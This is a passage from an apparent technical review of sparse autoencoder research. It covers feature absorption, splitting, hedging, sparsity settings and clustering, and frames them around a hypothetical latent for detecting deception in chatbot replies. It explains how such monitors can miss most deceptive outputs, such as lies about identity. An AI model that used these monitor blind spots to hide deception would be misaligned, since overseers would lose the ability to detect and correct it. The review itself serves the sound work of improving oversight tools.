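Suppose the dictionary has three such narrow latents, for lying about identity, inventing sources and hiding faults, and each covers a separate 30% of deceptive replies. Out of 1,000 deceptive replies, the "deception" latent fires on only the 100 that fit none of the three, so its recall is 0.1.

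A monitor based on this latent would miss 900 deceptive replies, including every lie about identity. It would miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents and catch only the rest, so the number of alarms would not change if the model started to lie about its identity twice as often.

Checking the latent by hand might not reveal the problem, because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, and all of these would be real deceptions. To find the missed cases, they would need to read deceptive texts on which it does *not* fire. As with the laptop replies, an alarm that combined the latents would catch these cases, but someone would first have to discover that the three narrow latents belong to the same concept.

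The model is the same throughout. The dot product of the activation with d is 1 for all 1,000 replies, so a probe along d would detect every one. A smaller dictionary, too small to include the three narrow latents, could also have a "deception" latent that fires on every reply. Whether a larger dictionary has latents for the three narrow concepts depends on how often they occur. If it does, the recall of the "deception" latent can drop from 1 to 0.1.

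### Absorption in toy data and in Gemma 2

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues checked that nested concepts cause absorption by building artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million examples. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

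The researchers then made a single change, so that the second feature could occur only together with the first. The first feature's latent no longer fired when the second feature was present, which was in a fifth of the first feature's occurrences. The second feature's latent now pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the first feature's strength vary, its latent still fired in most of the overlapping cases, but weakly. With both features at strength 1, it fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the first feature was alone. With the first feature at 0.75, it did not fire at all. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would have missed all these cases. A weaker form of absorption also appeared when the second feature occurred without the first 5% of the time. This matters because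 safety concepts rarely nest as neatly as "short" does within "words that start with S".

That word comes from the researchers' main example in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could detect its first letter. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. This second latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

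The team then tested whether this contribution affected the model's behaviour. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the "short" latent.

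Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption. It includes a case only if the main latents are completely off and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The experiments used first letters, which have unambiguous right answers but are a much simpler concept than deception. They show that a latent's name and its strongest examples are poor evidence of its recall, but they do not measure how many cases a real "deception" latent misses.

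### Splitting can come from the tool

Because of splitting and absorption, a large dictionary can have latents for three kinds of base64 text and none for base64 in general, even if the model has a general concept of base64. Dorrell's 2026 analysis shows that in the best possible solution to the SAE's training problem, no latent fires only when another latent is active. That solution therefore can't contain both a latent that fires on all base64 text and a latent that fires on only one kind of it.

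Dorrell derives this from the fact that, at an optimum, no small change to the latents' values lowers the loss. For this to hold, the other latents must still vary over enough of their usual range on the activations where a given latent is off. The range required depends on the angles between the latents' directions. Independent concepts easily meet this condition because the absence of one does not restrict the others.

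Dorrell gives "dog" and "labrador" as a pair that fails. The "labrador" latent never varies when the "dog" latent is off, because it is always off too. This makes the pair unstable unless the two directions are identical. The dictionary can fix this by splitting, which replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, or by absorption, which keeps the "dog" latent but has it fire only on dogs that no breed latent covers. Both make the latents mutually exclusive, which is stable. Absorption is therefore a form of splitting in which one latent covers whatever the others don't.

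A dictionary at its optimum would therefore break up a hierarchy even if the model represented it perfectly, so a missing latent is only weak evidence that the model lacks a general concept of base64 or deception. Finding out whether the model has one requires other evidence, such as a probe or a steering experiment.

To see whether real SAEs meet the condition, Dorrell tested one trained on GPT-2, a small older language model. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the roughly 14 million pairs formed from about 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the condition, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent that responds to French loan words in English text fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. Applying a dictionary to text unlike its training text can therefore produce nested latents,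 which may reflect the change of text rather than a hierarchy in the model.

Dorrell proved that, for data that varies along a single line, the best SAE needs one latent if the feature is off more than half the time, and otherwise needs two latents that point in opposite directions. If a model represented politeness on a scale from rude to polite, the trait could therefore appear as two latents.

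Dorrell acknowledges that the theory has limits. It describes an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty and no restriction on how the encoder computes its values, while real encoders are simpler. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may not be the best one. The test on GPT-2 covered pairs and some larger sets of latents, not every combination.

Simple encoders also have a geometric limit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of examples it applies to. A group of latents *detects* a concept if all of them fire on every example of it, and *separates* it if at least one of them also stays off on every example outside the concept. The "deception" latent with a recall of 0.1 fires on only a tenth of the deception examples, so it does not detect deception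 by this definition.

In a standard SAE, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of latents can separate a concept only if no other example falls between the concept's own examples. Suppose lies about identity form two clumps in activation space, with other lies in the gap between them. Any region the latents mark out that includes both clumps also includes some of the gap, however many latents the researcher adds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does not always solve the problem, especially for nested concepts.

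### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary may reduce the splitting, absorption and composition that large ones cause, but a dictionary with too few latents has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced to the reconstruction error.

Take the example of deception and lies about identity again, but give the SAE only one latent. Suppose that 80% of deceptive replies have the activation d and 20% have d + i. If the latent points exactly along d, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.20. If the latent tilts away from d towards i by an angle θ, the average error is

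0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

The average error is lowest, at 0.153, when the latent is tilted by about 13 degrees, so that its direction contains about 0.24 units of i for each unit of d. The tilted latent is worse than the untilted one on ordinary deceptions but better on lies about identity, and its average error is about 24% lower.

The toy experiment in *Feature Hedging* produced almost the same result. The researchers trained an SAE with one latent on two features. The second feature was present in 20% of the cases where the first was present, and never without it. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. Dorrell's theory also predicts this mixing. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the best "dog" latent includes some of the "labrador" direction.

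Hedging also occurs when concepts are not nested. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first than without it, the latent took in a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help with nested or negatively correlated features. It did help when the features were positively correlated but not nested, because a latent that mixed them would fire more often and incur a larger penalty. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first one exactly.

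Hedging makes a monitor noisier. Suppose deceptive replies mention money more often than honest ones do, and the dictionary has a latent for deception but none for money. The deception latent would include part of the money direction and might fire weakly on honest financial advice. If deception were rare in poems, the latent might include a negative component of the poetry direction and activate too weakly on a deceptive poem.

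To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with an unchanged copy, on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts that the new latents learned, those parts should move out of the old latents. They therefore measured how far the old latents' decoder directions shifted along the new ones, compared with the copy, and subtracted the shift they would expect along random directions. They used only decoder directions because absorption changes a broad latent's encoder direction but not its decoder direction.

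In Gemma 2 2B, hedging occurred at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much worse at 4,096 latents and below. In a separate test, one latent was added to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that changed the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, so it had probably contained part of the narrower concept.

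Shrinking a dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and enlarging it has the opposite effect. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce absorption but worsen hedging in the inner dictionaries.

### Sparsity as a second setting

A dictionary can have enough latents for every feature and still mix features together if too few latents can fire at once. Suppose an activation contains 11 features but the SAE can use only five latents. If each latent represents exactly one feature, the reconstruction leaves out the other six. The SAE can reduce its error by making each latent also partly represent features that tend to occur with its main one.

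In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activations from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with three values of L0.

| L0 of the SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 (too low) | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 (correct) | Every latent matched one feature |
| 18 (too high) | Many latents were correct, but others mixed features |

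The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents on average, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

Training would not find the correct dictionary either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so a small adjustment that mixes the features can always reduce the error. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One of the five features was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of that feature. The component was negative when the correlation was negative.

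Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. They suspect that such mixtures partly explain why steering with SAE latents often works poorly, because adding one latent's direction also adds or subtracts parts of many other features. Raising L0 later in training does not fully fix the latents. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one that started at 20 and moved down to 11 recovered the features.

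Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so researchers have to estimate it indirectly. In the artificial data, the latents' directions were closest to perpendicular, on average, when L0 was correct, because latents that share pieces of the same features point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied this test to SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity between directions rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200, across more than 100 tasks.

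The number of safety latents in *Safe-SAIL* peaked at an L0 of 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the values in *Qwen-Scope* and in Google's recommendation for Gemma 3 are also well below 200. An L0 of 200 may not be right for these other models, but the gap is large enough that researchers should test higher values before trusting a latent.

The best L0 seems to depend on the concept as well. In the first-letter study of Gemma 2 2B, the cleanest latents were in SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Lower values gave latents with high precision and low recall, and higher values gave latents with low precision and high recall. The results also varied by letter, and Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents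 in Gemma 2 2B and too low for others. A single average L0 may therefore not suit both a common concept and a rare one.

### Comparing dictionary sizes at the same sparsity

Dictionary size and L0 often change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference between two SAEs. Sarkar and Deka (2026) faced this problem in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* when they studied how many latents affect a model's output. They used public SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. Across 200 passages of text, they estimated how much the model's predictions depended on each latent. They counted a latent as causally important if this estimate was above a fixed threshold, set so that 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, or 328, would pass.

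In the standard set of SAEs, the count rose 88-fold, from 328 in the smallest dictionary to 28,801 in the largest, which was 64 times the size. L0 also varied across this set, so dictionary size alone may not explain the rise. When Sarkar and Deka used SAEs with nearly the same L0 at every size, the count rose only about fourfold, from 328 to 1,427. Over the same range, the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 rose almost 16-fold. Most of the extra latents in the larger dictionaries were therefore active but had little effect on the output.

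Even with L0 held fixed, the count fell to 171 at 65,536 latents before it recovered. Sarkar and Deka suggest that splitting caused the drop. If two narrow latents replace an important one, each may have too small an effect to pass the threshold. They could test this only indirectly because they had not saved the latents' directions. If they are right, a researcher who ranks latents by their individual effect could overlook an important concept because the dictionary splits it in two.

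The fourfold figure is less certain than the contrast between the two sets. With a threshold one-tenth as high, the count rose 21-fold at fixed L0, and the study failed the robustness criterion Sarkar and Deka set in advance. Holding L0 fixed makes dictionaries comparable, but the chosen value may not be right for any of them. A high score also does not mean that a latent matches a real feature. In a test on artificial data with 50 known causal directions, the latents recovered none of them at any of the eight dictionary sizes.

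## Whether one dictionary size is the right one

Dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities have different latents, so a researcher who finds no deception latent in one dictionary can always suspect that another has one. A single correct dictionary would settle the matter, because if it had no latent for deception, the model would have no feature for it either. Leask and colleagues call the latents of such a dictionary *canonical units*, meaning that they are unique (no other set is equally valid), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

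According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), if a layer had an ideal number of concepts, a dictionary with fewer latents would have to omit concepts or mix several in one latent, and a dictionary with more would have latents that never fire or duplicate each other. The ideal number depends on which concepts one wants to explain, and Zhang and Wang do not estimate it.

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs can find canonical units. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do not, and that no single size is right for every task. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model may have one fixed set of features, and that larger SAEs recover more of it.

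### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues worked with eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, doubling in size from 768 latents to 98,304. To compare two of them, they copied latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. The reconstruction error falls if a copied latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if the smaller SAE already had that information, because the stitched dictionary then adds it twice.

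Trying every combination of latents would take too much computing power, so the researchers sorted the latents by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A latent in the larger SAE counted as *novel* if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7, and as a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. Adding novel latents usually reduced the error. The researchers swapped reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

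Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some information about the phrase, not just describing it more coarsely.

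Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288 latents by adding novel latents and swapping the rest. Both operations reduced the error on average, and the swaps also reduced the number of active latents. Across all eight SAEs, the error fell each time the dictionary size doubled, from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.21 and 1.14 in the two largest. None of the smaller dictionaries was complete, but the experiment can't rule out that a much larger one would be. The number of novel latents depends on the similarity threshold, which the researchers set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploring the data.

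### Taking latents apart

Large dictionaries are closer to complete, but their latents may not be atomic. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them.

The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E, among others. The direction for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words that start with R. Some parts were less obvious, such as Californian cities in the direction for the Android operating system.

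To check the breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. Replacing each part's direction with its closest match from an ordinary SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Many latents in a large dictionary therefore look like combinations of latents from a small one.

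This is good evidence that the directions share components, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining them. The meta-SAE reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and sparsity, and different settings might have produced different components.

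### A dictionary with unlimited latents

Larger dictionaries can replace combinations of latents with single latents, and Dorrell worked out where this process would end for an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty. As with the "blue square" latent, one latent that points straight at an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two that combine to represent it, so with enough latents available, every activation could have its own latent.

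Activations can share a latent only if they differ in strength alone, which means they lie on the same *ray*, a half-line that starts at the decoder's offset c. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Activations very close to the offset need no latent, because encoding them would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error.

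Splitting therefore stops at a point that depends on the data and the penalty, not on which concepts the model has. Activations from a language model rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting would end with close to one latent per activation. A "deception" latent would be replaced by a separate latent for each deceptive sentence.

No real dictionary comes near this limit. Dorrell proves that the training problem becomes convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution, but the proof requires up to N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations. For a million activations, that is about 500 billion, and Dorrell calls the setting unrealistic. The result still matters for smaller dictionaries because it means nothing in the loss would make splitting stop at the level of a concept people care about.

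### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model has M directions, and that every activation is a sum of at most K of them:

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present in text x. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero. The directions must also be different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the activation. Formally, every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries must satisfy

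‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, for example, no two directions can be less than about 41 degrees apart. Peng and colleagues call the features in z *atomic features*, or atoms.

Their uniqueness theorem applies to any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same condition on its directions as A. If the atoms occur in every combination of K, at strengths that vary freely, no such dictionary can represent every text with fewer than K directions. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them for some text, and one that matches both M and K must be A itself. For example, if a model had 100,000 atoms and used up to 50 at a time, a dictionary with even one fewer direction would need at least 100 for some text.

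The theorem is compatible with the earlier example of composition, in which nine latents for coloured shapes replaced six, and only one was active at a time, because that example used fixed strengths. A "blue square" latent can perfectly rebuild an activation with blue and square both at strength 1, but not one with blue at 1 and square at 0.5. If the strengths vary freely, no finite list of fixed mixtures covers every ratio. Dorrell's dictionary avoids this problem by having a latent for every ray, but its directions then lie too close together to meet Peng and colleagues' condition, so both results can be true.

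### The recovery principle

A real SAE has far fewer latents than the model presumably has atoms, and it only approximates the activations. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

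where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The SAE must allow K active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the nth most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows at least as fast as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the dictionary size. With α = 2, quadrupling the dictionary size doubles the number of guaranteed atoms. As α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the exponent approaches 0, so a larger dictionary guarantees almost no additional atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

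Another theorem extends the principle to hierarchies in which each parent atom has two children, one of which is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE then has a latent for the parent and one for each child, each firing on almost the same texts as its atom. This seems to contradict Dorrell's finding that, in the best dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active.

One reason for the difference is that Dorrell's loss penalizes each active latent, so keeping the "deception" latent off during a lie about identity reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow up to K active latents without penalty, so keeping it off has no such benefit.

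The other reason is that the narrow feature may be stronger than the broad one. In full absorption, the broad latent's value is the strength of "deception" minus the strength of "lying about identity". If a text has deception at 0.5 and lying about identity at 1, the result is −0.5. A latent can't be negative, so the reconstruction is no longer exact. Peng and colleagues assume that such texts exist. The problem does not arise in the earlier worked example because both features had strength 1.

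They also checked their theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, so the doubt is about whether real models meet the premises.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one called Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of 90 million texts.

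They first checked whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE, where a match is a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These matches can't be a coincidence, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. However, two matching directions can still be 45 degrees apart.

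Latents with matching directions may also fire on different texts, since absorption can make a latent's recall fall sharply while barely changing its direction. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by how they fired, 59.7% persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Even by this measure, a third or more of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had no counterpart in at least one larger dictionary.

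The second test varied the training text. SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on different collections of text, shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched between collections, and only 1% did in a typical pair. Similar data therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap between SAEs. But at least four in ten latents in each comparison had no match, so the choice of text also matters a great deal.

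The third test was whether large SAEs recover both broad and narrow concepts. It used three hierarchies with known answers, covering places, biological species, and the first letters of words. At every level of all three, the best latents scored the highest average F1 in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The largest Gemini SAE also contained latents for successively narrower concepts, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

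Some broad latents disappeared at middle sizes and came back at large ones. The clearest case was the latent for the initial letter "a" in the Gemini SAEs. The table shows how often it fired for each of four two-letter beginnings, as a share of cases.

| Latents in the SAE | Latents allowed to fire | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
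| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with an analogy to molecules. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has only one latent for them, that latent mixes all three atoms and fires on every pet. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent. At 2,048 latents, the SAE did have separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each included part of the "a" direction.

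However, the largest SAE had more than a bigger dictionary: it could also use four times as many latents per text as the two smaller ones in the table. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small SAEs 128 active latents as well, the loss at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents. The experiment is therefore better evidence about sparsity than about lost latents returning as a dictionary grows. The persistence result does not have this weakness, because it also held when every SAE could use 128 latents.

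Sparsity could also explain part of what Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 SAEs had an average of 35 to 44 latents active at once. If GPT-2 uses more features than that at a time, training would have favored fusing scientist, Germany and fame into a single Einstein latent. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on less sparse dictionaries would test this directly. Peng and colleagues make the same prediction about the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose sparsity penalty they think was too high.

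### What the theory would need to cover safety concepts

None of these tests involved a chatbot or a safety concept. An embedding model produces one vector per text, whereas a chatbot has an activation for every token and uses it to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest activations inside language models as the natural next test. Also, nobody disputes which letter a word starts with, but people often disagree about what counts as deception.

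The theory's premises are also hard to meet. An SAE can separate two atoms only if some texts contain one without the other. If the chatbots in the training text deceived people whenever they were told to and never otherwise, the SAE could not separate deception from the instruction to deceive, however many latents it had. The theory also requires the right limit on active latents, which nobody knows for a language model, though Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest the limit need not be exactly right.

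The guarantee is hardest to meet for rare concepts. For a concept present in one text in a billion, it applies only if the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary have a combined frequency below one in a billion. This is much stricter than the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, which compares a concept's frequency only with the number of live latents. An SAE may recover the concept without the guarantee, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. The recovery principle is therefore most encouraging for broad, common concepts and offers little help with a narrow form of deception that hardly ever appears in the training text.

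### Dictionaries with several levels built in

Some researchers have changed the training so that one dictionary holds both broad and narrow latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents formed the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 formed the next, and so on up to all 65,536. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation h without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, training minimises the sum of their errors:

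Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. A lie about identity has the activation d + i, where d is the direction for deception and i is the direction for lying about identity. If the smallest dictionary has a "deception" latent but no latent for lying about identity, its squared error is 1 when the "deception" latent fires at strength 1 and 2 when it stays off. Larger dictionaries can compensate when the "deception" latent stays off, but the smallest can't because it lacks the narrower latent.

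On the first-letter test with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the standard SAE needed three. It reproduced 70% of the variation in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including names. In the 1,000-latent version, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-names latent without such gaps.

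Nested dictionaries still require a choice of size. Setting the smallest dictionary at 2,048 latents influences how broad a concept has to be to appear in it. The inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) imposes the hierarchy directly. It assigns narrow latents to a broader parent and lets them fire only when the parent does. This prevents a child from firing in place of its parent, but if a "deception" parent fails to fire on a case, none of its children can fire on it either.

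In tests on GPT-2, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. Cao and colleagues also found that two latents can fire together without being related. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times and days appeared to have a child that fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent fired weakly on them. The researchers therefore added a second criterion, that both latents must point towards the direction a probe finds for the child's concept. Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both criteria than the other designs did, but some of their pairs still failed, and many of their latents were dead.

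In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE, including two Matryoshka designs but not the Tree SAE, and found that absorption was still a central problem. They distinguish a hard form, in which the parent latent stays off, from a soft form, in which the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Matryoshka SAEs reduced the hard form but remained prone to the soft one. If a "deception" latent were softly absorbed by a latent for lies about identity, a monitor based on the "deception" latent would give its weakest readings on the clearest lies of that kind.

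Another design had a fixed hierarchy, so its parent and child latents reliably fired together, but the children were mostly no more specific than their parents. Even sensible-looking hierarchies had odd members. One Matryoshka SAE placed angels among the birds, and grouped billiards with swimming pools because English uses "pool" for both. Grandien and colleagues used only image data, so the results may not carry over to text. The trends were similar across three quite different image encoders, which suggests that they come from how the SAEs were trained.

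### Checking a finding at several sizes

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. Trying several sizes can also show whether a finding about the model depends on the dictionary.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) studies finetuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Chopra finetuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used Google's SAEs to see what had changed. For each task, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along them, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted the most affected latents into seven categories, including "collateral" for latents unrelated to anything the finetuning was meant to change.

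When the task was to call software tools, the share of collateral latents in a late layer depended strongly on the dictionary.

| Latents in the SAE | Affected latents examined | Collateral | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 40 | 17 | 42.5% |
| 65,536 | 50 | 13 | 26.0% |
| 262,144 | 50 | 6 | 12.0% |

A developer who used the smallest dictionary might conclude that finetuning had disturbed a lot of unrelated knowledge, while one who used the largest might see mostly targeted changes. Chopra suggests small dictionaries bundle unrelated concepts into one latent. Narrow latents may also be easier to describe, and so to assign to one of the other categories.

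The share also fell at each step for refusal training in both layers tested, and for mathematics in the late layer. The late-layer refusal shares were 40%, 20% and 10%, but each came from only ten latents, so the fall could be due to chance. The other four combinations of task and layer showed no steady decline.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the latents that fired in Gemma 3 27B at the end of an English sentence with those that fired at the end of its Russian paraphrase. Of the latents that fired on either sentence, an average of 39% fired on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The pattern also held in dictionaries of other sizes and sparsities, so the conclusion that some latents respond to meaning regardless of language does not depend on one choice of dictionary.

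Karne's main result, about the labels that language models write for latents, has less support of this kind. Karne selected latents whose labels described content and which fired on both the English and the Russian version of a sentence. In a late layer, these latents failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions differed only in their letters, not in meaning. A latent labelled "deception" could therefore miss deception in Serbian even if it detects it well in English.

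Karne repeated the label test on three sizes of model, but compared dictionary sizes only for the overlap between languages. The label test used SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20, which is very low. Dictionaries this sparse tended to have low recall in the first-letter study, so a larger or less sparse one might miss fewer sentences.

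## Clustering, where one resolution may not show both large and small groups

Unlike an SAE, k-means puts each activation in only one group, so a deceptive reply about medicine has to go either with other deceptive replies or with other replies about medicine. If the subject affects the activation more than the deception does, the reply will probably go with medicine. Adding clusters does not remove this constraint, because each new cluster takes its members from existing ones. A larger SAE, by contrast, can add latents that fire alongside the old ones.

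Deceptive replies are presumably a small share of what a chatbot writes, so clustering can reveal them only if it gives a small group its own cluster. K-means often splits the larger groups before it separates a small one.

### How the number of clusters decides whether a small group appears

With two clusters, minimising the k-means error amounts to maximising

N₁N₂‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the clusters and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centres. As *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) points out, for a given distance between the centres this is largest when the clusters are equal in size. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are deceptive. Separating them gives N₁N₂ = 20 × 980 = 19,600, while dividing the replies into equal halves, say short and long, gives 250,000. Separating the deceptive replies is therefore the better solution only if it puts the two centres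 more than about 3.6 times as far apart as dividing by length does.

Using more clusters can reveal the small group. In another invented example, the 980 honest replies differ only in length, and their activations spread evenly along a line 4 units long. The 20 deceptive replies all lie at one point, 1 unit to the side of the line's midpoint. The table gives the approximate k-means error for the best solution of each kind.

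| Number of clusters | Error if the deceptive replies join an honest cluster | Error if they have their own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 145 |
| 5 | 70 | 82 |
| 6 | 55 | 52 |

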